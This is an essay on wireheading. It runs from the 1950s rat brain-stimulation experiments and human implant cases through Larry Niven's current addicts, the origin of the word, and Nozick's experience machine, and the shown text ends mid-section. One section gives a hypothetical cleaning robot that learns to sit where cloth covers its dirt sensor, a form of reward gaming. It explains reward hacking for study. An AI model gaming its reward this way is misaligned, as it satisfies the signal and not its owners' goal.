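# Wireheading: from Larry Niven's fiction to reward tampering in AI safety

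## The electrode experiments, and what reward means in brains and machines

Wireheading means raising one's own pleasure or reward signal directly, instead of through whatever would normally cause it. A person could do this by running a current through an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The term also covers an artificial agent that takes control of the signal its designers use to train it, and so gets a perfect score without doing the job. The terminology comes from Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it.

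Both senses of wireheading are based on brain stimulation reward, a laboratory finding from the 1950s that animals will work for a short electrical pulse to certain regions of the brain. Some rats starved in a later experiment, on a feeding schedule that almost nobody mentions. Most people who have heard of the finding know it as a story about rats that pressed a lever until they died, and Niven's stories present it that way too. The difference between the experiment and the story affects what one can infer about people or software.

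### A misplaced electrode

When the psychologist James Olds came to McGill University, he knew a good deal about learning but little about the brain. He planned to study the reticular system, a part of the midbrain that governs sleep and waking, and Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. On Olds's first attempt, the electrode lodged well forward of its target. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) attributes the discovery that followed to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight".

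Late in 1953 Olds let this rat wander in an open enclosure and gave its brain a brief shock whenever it approached one corner. Researchers at Yale had just found places in the brain where stimulation drove animals away, and Olds more or less expected the same result, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* (1965), a review from the University of Michigan. The rat kept going back to the corner. Olds at first put this down to curiosity, but in a 1956 *Scientific American* article (excerpted at length on the HedWeb page *James Olds*) he described the tests that changed his mind. He could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for a day and put the rat on a T-shaped platform, with mash at the end of both arms and a shock given halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway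 point, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

Others had stimulated the same tissue without noticing the effect. Norgren mentions Erna and Frederic Gibbs, who in 1936 stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains and found three that made the cats purr, all in the area where Olds later recorded his highest rates. The Gibbses were studying convulsions, and Norgren thinks it took someone trained in the psychology of learning to see that the animal was learning.

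Milner then built a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal presses a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. Pressing the lever closed a circuit through the electrode, so the rat could stimulate its own brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports tests of electrodes in several places, with the strongest results from the septal area, which lies near the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure, in which the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The experimenters scored each 30-second interval by whether the rat had pressed at least once, and they counted a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than with it off. One rat stimulated itself more than 7,500 times in twelve hours of testing.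 Olds and Milner called the control this reward gave them over rats with septal electrodes "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used". At other sites the current did not affect how much the rats pressed, and at a few the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

The rats stopped pressing soon after the current was cut. The first animal in the box was pressing about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the power after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock it hadn't pressed for was enough to start it again.

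### What a rat would put up with

Over the next few years, Olds mapped the effect and measured its strength. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats stepped on a pedal that delivered no current about 25 times in the first hour, because it stood in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. A rewarding current raised the rate above 200 an hour. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat could not keep the current on by leaning on the pedal.

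How often the rats pressed depended on where the electrode tip lay. They pressed about 200 times an hour for stimulation in the front of the forebrain, often 5,000 times in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times in one part of the midbrain. The rewarding area was also large. Of 76 electrodes Olds placed throughout the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats approach, 11 made them avoid, and the rest had no measurable effect. These results were hard to reconcile with the leading theory of the day, which held that reward is only the easing of a drive such as hunger or pain. On that theory, a current that adds excitation to the brain should be punishing.

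A rat pressing a pedal in a small box might have been acting on some local compulsion and not seeking anything, so Olds put rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. On the first run of the first day, they took over 100 seconds on average to reach it. On the first run of the fourth day they took 12, though they had received no brain stimulation since the day before. To test the strength of the drive, Olds used an obstruction box, in which a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another. He raised the shock to the feet until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured for food. In some cases, Olds judged the drive to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

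Olds mentions no deaths in these tests. He ran many of his animals for an hour a day, and they kept up the same rate for months. He also left some rats with the pedal for two days without a break. The tireless pressing in the popular story depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward appeared to reach ordinary satiation. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times when given a full 24 hours.

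Even there, rats did not always prefer more current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that delivered the same pulses, but one lever slightly raised the current for the next press and the other slightly lowered it. Each rat switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range during sessions of four and six hours.

### The rats that starved

Two groups independently published the starvation result in 1965. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour pressing for stimulation instead of food, and lost weight until they starved. The schedule explains much of this result, because the stimulation competed with the rats' only short meal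 of the day. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had reported that rats with constant access to both food and stimulation pressed for stimulation a great deal but also ate.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, show most clearly which rats neglect food and water for brain stimulation, and why. They tested 16 rats that reliably self-stimulated. At first, the rats could drink only by pressing a lever during a daily 30-minute session. For four days, a second lever in the same session delivered brain stimulation, and eight rats almost entirely neglected the water. After two weeks' recovery, Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at their usual rates. All eight rats that neglected food and water had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through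 the side of the hypothalamus, or in a midbrain area where its fibres converge. None of the others had an electrode in the bundle.

One explanation at the time was that the current turned off hunger, so the rat starved because it felt full. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording each rat's pattern of self-stimulation on tape, then playing it back into the rat's brain while only the food or water lever was working. The rats received the same pulses at the same moments in the session without pressing for them, and they ate and drank normally. The rats had neglected food because they could earn the stimulation, and Rossi and Stutz concluded that they preferred the stronger and more immediate reward.

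A much later experiment fits this reading. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) describes rats that received continuous stimulation of the same bundle for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within three weeks and then gained weight. The paper says this refutes the starvation story, but these rats had no lever and no choice to make. The result shows that the current does not by itself ruin an animal's health, which the tape experiment already suggested.

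*Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) describes an experiment in which five mildly hungry rats chose, on each trial, between one burst of stimulation to the medial forebrain bundle and one or two sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no preference. Each choice of stimulation produced a single half-second burst followed by a five-second pause, so the rats could not get bursts as rapidly as Olds's animals did. That probably explains much of the difference from Olds's results, though the experiment did not test it. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the idea that a pulse to the right spot beats any natural reward in any setting.

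### Electrodes in people

By the early 1950s, surgeons had put electrodes into human brains as therapy, and a patient might be able to say what the rats felt. The Michigan review of 1965 noted that patients' own reports "have not been extensive". Electrodes near the pathway that produced the fastest pressing in rats had caused "extreme euphoria" in some people. Electrodes elsewhere had dulled pain or given a feeling of well-being, and several patients told the investigator that they wanted to marry him.

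The best-known cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) showed that the lever-pressing method used with rats also worked with a human patient. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath asked two patients why they pressed. One, a man with narcolepsy, used a septal button to keep himself awake. The other, a man with epilepsy, could stimulate several sites. The septal button felt good to him, in a sexual way, but the button he pressed most often stimulated his thalamus and made him irritable. He said he kept pressing it because he felt he was about to recover a memory. Heath concluded that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

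The patient whom later writers quote is known as B-19. Charles Moan and Heath reported in 1972 that he stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, using a portable unit wired to his septal region. They wrote that he felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, protested whenever they took the unit away, and pleaded for a few more presses. B-19 was a 24-year-old gay man, and Moan and Heath were trying to make him heterosexual. They paired the stimulation with heterosexual material, then hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity.

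Heath's programme ran for about three decades and involved roughly a hundred patients, many of whom had schizophrenia and were in a poor position to refuse. The electrodes carried a risk of infection and bleeding in the brain, and the evidence that they helped anyone was weak. Alan Baumeister, who published a history of the programme in 2000, judged it deficient by the standards of its time. Heath's reports provide some evidence, but he had a strong interest in the result, and his patients' consent cannot be taken for granted.

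A case from ordinary pain medicine is in some ways more informative. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus and a dial to control it. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical details. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the amplitude. At times she begged someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, the habit came to be accompanied by anxiety attacks and long spells of near-total inactivity. She is one patient, and most people with implanted electrodes do not behave this way. But although she does not seem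 to have been happy, her behaviour comes closer than anything in Heath's reports to the addiction that fiction writers imagined.

### Wanting and liking

A rate of 5,000 presses an hour doesn't establish that the animal feels enormous pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career showing why. He separates "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after it. The word "reward" covers both, and they usually occur together, since we tend to want what we enjoy. But Berridge claims that they depend on different brain mechanisms and can occur separately.

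To test this, Berridge needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal works, so he used facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that the medial forebrain bundle helps to carry. The rats no longer wanted food. They stopped seeking it and would have starved without a feeding tube. But they still liked sugar, licking their lips at it as much as before.

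Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes many rats eat even when they are full. If the current made food more delicious, the rats should lick their lips more. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein found no more licking than usual and, if anything, more signs of disgust, so the rats ate more without seeming to enjoy the food more. Olds had noticed in 1958 that the electrodes that made his rats eat were usually the ones that produced extremely high rates of pressing. He remarked that this was odd if reward means relief from a drive, but it is much less odd if the current increases wanting.

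So a high rate of pressing is good evidence that an animal wants the next pulse, but poor evidence of how the last one felt. The same is true of people. Berridge has pointed out that the published accounts of B-19 contain the experimenters' descriptions of pleasure but no exclamation of delight from the man himself. Other patients did report euphoria, so we can't conclude that electrodes never give pleasure, but the often-quoted press counts don't distinguish pleasure from an urge to keep pressing.

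### Reward in a learning machine

In computing, "reward" has a thinner meaning. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. The number is the reward signal. The rule or program that produces it from what happens is the reward function. The usual formal objective is to maximise the expected value of the sum

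r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Take a cleaning robot with a dirt sensor on its underside. Every minute the sensor reads the floor from 0 (spotless) to 10 (filthy), and the reward function is ten minus the reading. The robot keeps an estimate V of what each activity pays, and after each try it corrects the estimate by a tenth of the error:

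V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Suppose sweeping pays 6 on average and the robot has learned this. One day it blunders under the sofa, where a scrap of loose cloth covers the sensor. The reading drops to 0 and the reward is 10. Its estimate for sitting under the sofa, which began at 0, rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and after nine visits it passes 6. From then on a robot that picks the activity with the highest estimate will sit under the sofa. Had it never gone there, the estimate would have stayed at 0 and it would have gone on sweeping. (Later writers distinguish cases like this from reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward.)

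"Goal" is the least precise of these terms. It can refer to the owner's goal, which is a clean floor, or to the formal objective, which is a large sum of rewards. The robot may also have a goal of its own, meaning an outcome it steers toward and would find new routes to if someone moved the furniture. A robot that sweeps well might be steering toward less dirt or toward lower dirt readings, or it might just run its brushes whenever it sees a carpet. In an ordinary room, all three earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the rewards which explanation is right.

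Up to a point, the robot resembles the rat. In both cases, a signal that normally tracks something useful can arrive without it, and the learner still acts on the signal. Both also depend on the signal following an action. Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored their food when they could earn the pulses but ate when the pulses came regardless of what they did, much as the robot credits a reward to whatever it has just done. The mechanisms are similar too. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons fire in proportion to a prediction error, the counterpart of the term r − V in the robot's rule. The neurons fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, don't respond to one that the animal has learned to expect, and fall quiet when an expected one fails to come.

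The comparison between brains and machines fails in other respects. A brain has no single wire carrying a single number. Olds found some sites where hunger raised the rate of pressing and others where male hormones did, and these were usually different sites. At one electrode, a castrated rat pressed eagerly after an injection of testosterone and not at all without it. Nothing in the robot's arithmetic corresponds to liking. A reward of 10 is larger than a reward of 6, but the update rule works the same way whether or not anything feels good. The formal objective also sets no ceiling on the sum of rewards, whereas Stein and Ray's rats, given one lever to raise the current and another to lower it, used both.

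Another difference is that no rat or patient sought the electrode for the sake of the current. Surgeons implanted it for other reasons, and the subjects began to want the stimulation only after the first few pulses. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what stimulation does to a creature that has already had some, but they cannot show what a creature would do if it understood the electrode in advance, had never felt its current, and could decide whether to have the electrode implanted.

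## Niven's current addicts and the word wirehead, 1969 to the 1980s

The American writer Larry Niven, who began publishing in 1964, wrote about people who seek out a wire in the brain for pleasure, which nobody in the electrode experiments had done. In Known Space, the shared future where he set many of his stories, customers can pay to have a wire run into the brain's pleasure centre. They connect it to a wall socket through a small transformer called a droud and feel bliss for as long as the current flows. Niven called these people current addicts, and later wireheads. Most of them die of self-neglect, like the rats in the popular version of Olds's experiments.

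Niven's characters know about the rats and what usually happens to addicts. He can therefore explore who would start despite knowing this, which the laboratory work could not address.

### Owen Jennison's room

*Galaxy Science Fiction* published "The Organleggers" in January 1969, and it was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". The detective story is set in 2123, on an Earth of eighteen billion people. Surgeons can replace almost any worn-out organ, but donors are scarce, and gangs of organleggers kidnap people and sell their parts. The narrator, Gil Hamilton, works for the ARM, the United Nations police. He is waiting for a break in the case of a gang lord named Loren when a Los Angeles inspector, Julio Ordaz, phones about a body. The dead man is carrying the papers of Owen Jennison, who once spent three years mining asteroids with Gil.

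AbeBooks' listing for *Death by Ecstasy* reprints the opening pages, which are largely an argument about Owen's character. Gil starts to doubt what he sees before anyone mentions a cause of death. The apartment is a windowless box with furniture that folds into the walls and floor, and Gil thinks it would have driven Owen mad. Ordaz replies that a Belter, someone from the asteroids, would hardly be claustrophobic. Gil concedes the point, since Owen used to fly alone for three months at a time in a cabin too small to stand up in.

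Gil's better point is that nothing in the room is really Owen's. Belters own very little and guard what they have. Owen should have had his phial of Marsdust, or the bit of nickel-iron surgeons once took out of his chest. The closet holds one set of street clothes, a paper shirt, a pair of shoes and an overnight case, all new.

Ordaz suggests that Owen may not have noticed his surroundings. Niven describes the small black cylinder on top of Owen's head, with a cord running from it to the wall, only after this. Owen has a month's growth of beard. He has starved to death, although the kitchen alcove is open in the same small room and a supermarket on the third floor delivers food to any tenant who phones.

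Ordaz's suggestion accounts for almost everything that bothered Gil. A current addict wouldn't miss his souvenirs or mind the lack of a window, and he might well not call an old friend. It doesn't explain why Owen became an addict, and Gil's case now rests on his belief that Owen would never have done so. Sales, in *The Long Arm of Gil Hamilton, Larry Niven*, a scathing review of the collection that includes the story, bluntly summarizes the reasoning: the apparent suicide contradicts everything Gil knows about his friend, so of course it's murder.

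The physical evidence supports Gil. According to *Good Science, Bad Characters* (mtvessel, 2014), the plug in Owen's head had a short circuit, and the man who sold it is a contact for one of the city's chief organleggers. Somebody murdered Owen and made his death look self-inflicted.

Before he had that evidence, Gil was relying on having known Owen very well, but some time ago. Ordaz points out that Gil didn't even know his friend was on Earth, and people do change. The story proves Gil right, but Niven could as easily have proved him wrong, so the plot isn't evidence that character predicts who will plug in. It does show how natural the inference seems, because readers accept almost at once that a certain kind of man would refuse the wire and that his refusal is a settled fact about him.

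Gil's argument is also limited to what Owen would choose before he had felt any current. His strength of character could have kept him away from the droud, but once the current was on, he sat in his chair and starved like any other addict. The murderers were counting on that.

Owen is grinning when Gil finds his body because, as Niven explains, little more than dried skin covered "the natural grin of his skull". A reader will probably take the grin as a sign of the ecstasy in the title. *Novella Review*, a post on a blog about older science fiction, reads it that way and describes Owen as smiling the whole time he starved. But the grin is poor evidence of what Owen felt, just as a count of lever presses is poor evidence of what a rat felt.

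### Only themselves to blame

According to *Novella Review*, most people in Gil's world blame current addicts for their own addiction. They reason that nobody has a droud installed without knowing it will cause addiction, so anyone who has one must have asked for it. A killer can therefore hide a murder by forcing a droud on his victim, because people will assume the victim consented.

The view that addicts are weak was common in the science fiction of the time. Silverberg (1974), a leading science fiction writer, surveyed the genre for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse in *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*. He found that until quite recently authors had treated drug users much as mainstream novelists treated heavy drinkers, as people whose habit showed a weak character. After about 1965, more of them wrote about drugs with sympathy or even enthusiasm. He thought writers were following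 public opinion, since most of them sold to a mass market and kept to its morals. Niven published "The Organleggers" in 1969, but his attitude to the addict in it is that of the earlier period.

Silverberg's survey covers chemicals but not electrodes, though some of its stories anticipate Niven's. In "The Addicts", which *Galaxy* published in 1952 under the name William Morrison, a married couple keep a lighthouse on a lonely asteroid. The husband takes a drug that makes him so agreeable that no conversation with him lasts, and his wife is desperately bored. He decides to give her an addictive dose in secret. As in Niven's story, one person addicts another without asking, though the husband means it kindly.

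Frederik Pohl's "What to Do Until the Analyst Comes" (1956) is about a supposedly harmless, non-addictive chewing gum that makes people happy. Soon everyone chews it except the narrator, who is allergic. The chewers insist they could quit at any time if they had a reason to, but they never have one. Pohl's gum is in some ways more unsettling than the droud, because its users don't starve and their behaviour can be explained without a loss of self-control. They prefer the gum, but by the time anyone asks them to judge it, it has already made them content. The narrator's abstinence shows little about his character because it results from an allergy, whereas Gil thinks Owen would have refused the wire because of who he was.

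### The tasp and Louis Wu

A droud addict usually controls the plug, but Niven's other device, the tasp, lets someone else stimulate the target's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. The target is helpless while the stimulation lasts and may crave it badly afterwards. People who come to depend on a tasp and then lose it can fall into a depression that ends in madness or suicide. Some people in Known Space still treat it as a sort of practical joke. They hide, turn the tasp on an angry or miserable stranger, and call this making the stranger's day.

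In *Ringworld* (1970), the tasp is a tool for control. Louis Wu, a bored two-hundred-year-old man, joins an expedition to a gigantic artificial ring around a distant star. Nessus, a member of an alien species called puppeteers, brings a tasp. When the expedition needs help from Prill, a former crew member of one of the ring's ships, Nessus uses the tasp to condition her to help, much as Olds had steered his first rat around a box.

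An addict with a droud gets pleasure without doing anything, and so stops doing anything and can starve in an armchair. Prill gets the same sort of stimulation only when it suits Nessus, who needs her alert and useful, and this can make her a willing assistant.

Louis is a current addict when *The Ringworld Engineers* (1979–80) opens. The Hindmost, a puppeteer, has him kidnapped for a second expedition and expects to control him through his addiction. Louis gives up the current, and the Hindmost loses that hold over him. Louis is the only recovered wirehead in Niven's stories.

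Louis's case doesn't fit well with how people in Gil's time saw current addicts. He is resourceful and has two centuries of experience, but he still plugs in. If character determines who uses the wire, then either Louis lacked something that Owen had, or a capable person can also become bored enough to try it. Niven still makes recovery a matter of will. Louis stops because he decides to, and nobody else in Known Space manages it.

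### Does the wire select for willpower?

Niven extends the idea from individuals to the species. In Known Space, current is so pleasant and so easy to get that it acts as natural selection. People who can't resist it die, leaving those who can to have the children, and over the generations humanity becomes harder to tempt. *Ringworld* applies the same reasoning in two other cases. The puppeteers have rigged lotteries for the right to bear children to breed lucky humans, and a long series of lost wars has made the Kzinti, a fierce catlike species, more cautious by killing off the most aggressive males.

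Simple arithmetic shows how fast this could go. Suppose that a share p of the population would take up the wire if they had the chance, that children inherit this disposition exactly, and that a fraction s of the susceptible people die of it before having any children. If everyone else has equally large families, the susceptible share in the next generation is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If one person in five is susceptible and half of those die childless, the share falls to 11% after one generation, 6% after two and less than 1% after five. Owen dies in 2123, and *Ringworld* begins in 2850. At thirty years per generation, the gap is about 24 generations, enough to make susceptible people extremely rare.

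But Louis Wu becomes an addict anyway, which could happen because the assumptions behind this kind of selection may not hold. It works only on people who die before they have finished having children. In Louis's time a drug called boosterspice keeps people young for centuries, so someone who takes up the wire after his two-hundredth birthday may already have passed on his genes. Children are also unlikely to inherit the disposition exactly. If upbringing, grief or boredom accounts for much of it, each generation will produce new addicts no matter how many died in the last one.

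The larger assumption is that resisting the wire is the same as having self-control. The rat experiments give this little support. Whether Rossi and Stutz's rats neglected their food depended on where the electrode was, and nothing in the results suggests that the rats that kept eating had more willpower. In Known Space, the surgeon puts every wire in the right place, so people would differ mainly in whether they chose to have the operation. But they might decline it for reasons other than self-control, such as being happy already, squeamish about surgery, or poor.

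Stanton Coblentz's "The Glowworm Flower" (1936), an older story that Silverberg summarises, reverses the pattern. A plant from space gives off a fragrance that addicts many of Earth's finest minds, while duller people are relatively immune. Such a plague would select for dullness. Neither writer had data, and the two stories differ mostly in who the author expected to become addicted.

### When the word appeared

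Limited evidence suggests that Niven coined "wirehead" after the 1969 story, where the usual account places it. When he explains the droud at the end of the scene in Owen's apartment, where "wirehead" would fit naturally, he calls the device "a current addict's transformer". A contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, browsed the whole story in *The Long ARM of Gil Hamilton*, the collection that Sales reviewed, and saw "current addiction" but no "wirehead". The contributor found the word in "The Defenseless Dead", the next story in the book. Inventaire's *The Defenseless Dead* says that story was first published in 1973, in Roger Elwood's anthology *Ten Tomorrows*.

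There are several reasons for caution. Someone browsing a novella can easily miss a word. The copy was also a collection, which Sales dates to 1976, so its text may differ from the versions in the 1969 magazine and the 1973 anthology. A commenter on *Novella Review* who has talked with Niven at length says that he heavily rewrote "ARM", the third story in the same book. *Ringworld* came out between the two stories, and nobody in the thread reports having searched it.

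The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which grew out of a project of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, orders its entries by the earliest use its editors have found. It lists "organlegging" under 1969, but doesn't list "wirehead" under any year from 1969 to 1974. Its editors describe it as a work in progress, so the word's absence from those years is weak evidence. On this evidence, Niven was using the word by 1976 and very probably by 1973. The claim for 1969 looks wrong, though a search of the original *Galaxy* text could still prove it right.

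Some people think the word is older than Niven's stories. In the Straight Dope thread, one contributor traces it to William Burroughs's novel *Naked Lunch* (1959). The writer of a later post, going by memory and without time to find the page, says that Burroughs's characters have their pleasure centres hooked up and are called wireheads. Someone who owned a Spanish translation couldn't recall any such thing. The contributor who first suggested Burroughs also thought that Niven hadn't used "wirehead" until *The Ringworld Engineers*, but Niven had used it several years earlier. Anyone with a searchable copy of *Naked Lunch* could test the claim, but there is no good reason to accept it until someone produces the passage.

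The word "wirehead" is easy to make up, so two authors could have arrived at it independently, which makes any claim about who coined it less secure. An addict of this kind has a wire in the head, and "head" was already slang for a drug user. Silverberg's survey includes a 1970 novel by Brian Aldiss about an "acid-head war" fought in Europe with psychedelic weapons. Another science fiction writer, F. Paul Wilson, called his version of the wirehead a "buttonhead".

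The word also acquired senses unrelated to pleasure. In his Shaper/Mechanist stories, Bruce Sterling used "wirehead" for people who link their minds to computers or other machines. Science fiction already had a verb for this, "jack in", which the Historical Dictionary dates to 1970. Among programmers, a wirehead was a hardware hacker, especially one who worked on communications equipment, or an expert in local networks. According to the *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, such people can make an Ethernet terminator out of spare resistors. The online computing dictionary FOLDOC repeats the entry in *wirehead* (1995).

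According to both glossaries, the hacker sense probably comes from science fiction slang for an addict of electrical brain stimulation. That is plausible, since many programmers read science fiction, but the word could also have arisen independently of Niven as a name for people who work with cables all day.

### Other writers' wires

The idea predates the word. The Straight Dope thread also mentions Cordwainer Smith's story "Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!", from April 1959, which uses the device without the name. Olds had described his rats in *Scientific American* in 1956, so a writer could have read about them well before Smith's story appeared. The commenter on *Novella Review* describes Niven's method as finding a hook in a science magazine or an Isaac Asimov article and building on it.

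Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* (1972) is closer to the medical experiments. Surgeons implant forty electrodes in Harry Benson's brain to control his seizures. The stimulation meant to stop a seizure also reaches his pleasure centre, and he begins to have more seizures, as any learner might when a reward reliably follows something it does. Benson never decides to become an addict, and a patient with more self-control might have done no better, because the fault lies in the device his doctors built.

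Spider Robinson, by contrast, wrote about someone who plugs in knowing what will happen. His story "God Is an Iron" appeared in *Omni* in May 1979, and a slightly altered version became the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). The title is a bitter joke that someone who commits irony must be an iron, just as someone who commits a felony is a felon. Karen Scholz, one of the novel's main characters, has tried to kill herself by wireheading. She meant to stay plugged in permanently, because constant current takes away the desire for food and drink. The novel also has a villain who can produce the same effect in his victims from a distance, as Nessus does with the tasp.

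Unlike Owen, Karen chose death by current. Owen seems to have made the same choice when Ordaz finds him, but the plot shows that he never would have. Karen understood the device, nobody forced her, and nothing suggests that she was too weak to resist a temptation. She wanted to die, and the wire was a pleasant way to do it. So even when Robinson imagines a person who accepts the wire with full knowledge, he gives her a reason that has little to do with wanting to live in bliss.

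## Would a person plug in? Philosophers and transhumanists from 1974

Few of Robinson's readers would share Karen Scholz's reason for accepting the wire. Five years earlier, the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick had put a similar choice to his readers directly, and he made the offer as attractive as he could. His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is mainly a defence of the minimal state, but a few pages describe a machine that gives its user any experience she wants. Nozick thought most people would turn it down, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel.

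### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a customer floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know she is in the tank. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick her next two years of experiences from a large library. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs her help.

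Nozick refined his thought experiment in 1989. A person now chooses once, for the rest of her life. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machine, and a randomising device can supply surprises.

His target was the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. The best-known form of it is hedonism, on which a life is good or bad for the person living it entirely because of its pleasures and pains. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, lay out the usual argument against hedonism in three steps:

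1. If hedonism were true, almost all reasonable people would connect to the machine.
2. Almost all reasonable people would not connect.
3. So hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is easy to doubt. Hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, so it predicts their choices only if they choose what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* raises a related objection to inferring what is valuable from what people value. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake.

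A more careful version of the argument uses the refusal as evidence. Nozick stipulates that life in the machine would feel much better, yet most people still choose reality, even when told to ignore their duties to others. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for why they value it is that it really is good for them. This version does not depend on everyone choosing well. But it can fail if something else explains the refusal better, and most of the later debate is about alternative explanations.

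Nozick gave three reasons why people would not plug in. First, they want to do certain things, and they want the experience of doing them only for that reason. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who had been in the tank for a long time was no sort of person at all, neither brave nor kind nor witty. Third, many people want contact with something deeper than a man-made world.

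Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine could first make the customer brave and witty, and a result machine could bring about in the world whatever she would have achieved. He thought people would still be dissatisfied, because the machines would be living their lives for them. In 1989 he added the case of a happy man who never finds out that his friends snicker at his paintings, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child, even though it feels fine to the man living it.

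Nozick thought pleasure had some value. In *The examined life*, Nozick (1989) says that we wouldn't plug into an anaesthetising machine either. He objected to spending a whole life in the experience machine, but not to a short visit, which might teach its user something or give pleasures that would be acceptable "in limited doses".

### The machine and the electrode

Nozick's machine also works through electrodes, but it supplies an entire apparent life, while Niven's droud supplies only pleasure. Some of the reasons for refusing the machine therefore don't apply to the droud. A droud addict can see the room he is sitting in and has no false beliefs about his wife or his paintings, so he isn't deceived as the happy man is. But he does even less than the person in the tank, who at least thinks she is writing a novel, and it is even harder to say what kind of person he is.

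A person might also refuse an electrode because she expects to lose the ability to stop, since brain stimulation makes its subjects want the next pulse. Nozick left this problem out. His customer comes out of the machine every two years and chooses again, apparently with a clear head.

Someone could also accept Nozick's machine but refuse the electrode. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) pointed out that Nozick's machine offers much more than pleasure, including chances to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A person who plugs in for these isn't acting as a hedonist. Inglis therefore described a machine that gives only pleasure, which is much closer to the droud, and found that people widely rejected it.

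In a survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people said they would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% said they would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that more people accepted the pill because they are used to taking pills and because this one leaves them able to perceive the world as it is.

The two results are compatible if people's objection is to losing everything else. Unlike someone in a pure pleasure machine, who has only the pleasure, someone who takes the pill can still go to work and recognise her friends, although her feelings may no longer fit what happens to her. Differences in wording could also explain part of the gap, since small changes to these stories shift the percentages considerably. But if the first explanation is right, a droud that let its user get on with her life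 would tempt many people who would be horrified by Owen Jennison's.

### Telling people they are already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing Nozick's question by asking whether people would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, put the question to students and published the results in 2010. In his scenario, as described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake and your brain has been in an experience machine all your life. He apologises and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

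If people value reality for its own sake, most should choose to leave the machine. De Brigard gave groups of 24 students different accounts of their life outside it. Only three of the 24 chose reality when it meant life in a maximum-security prison, and half did when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, students were told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59% stayed in the machine.

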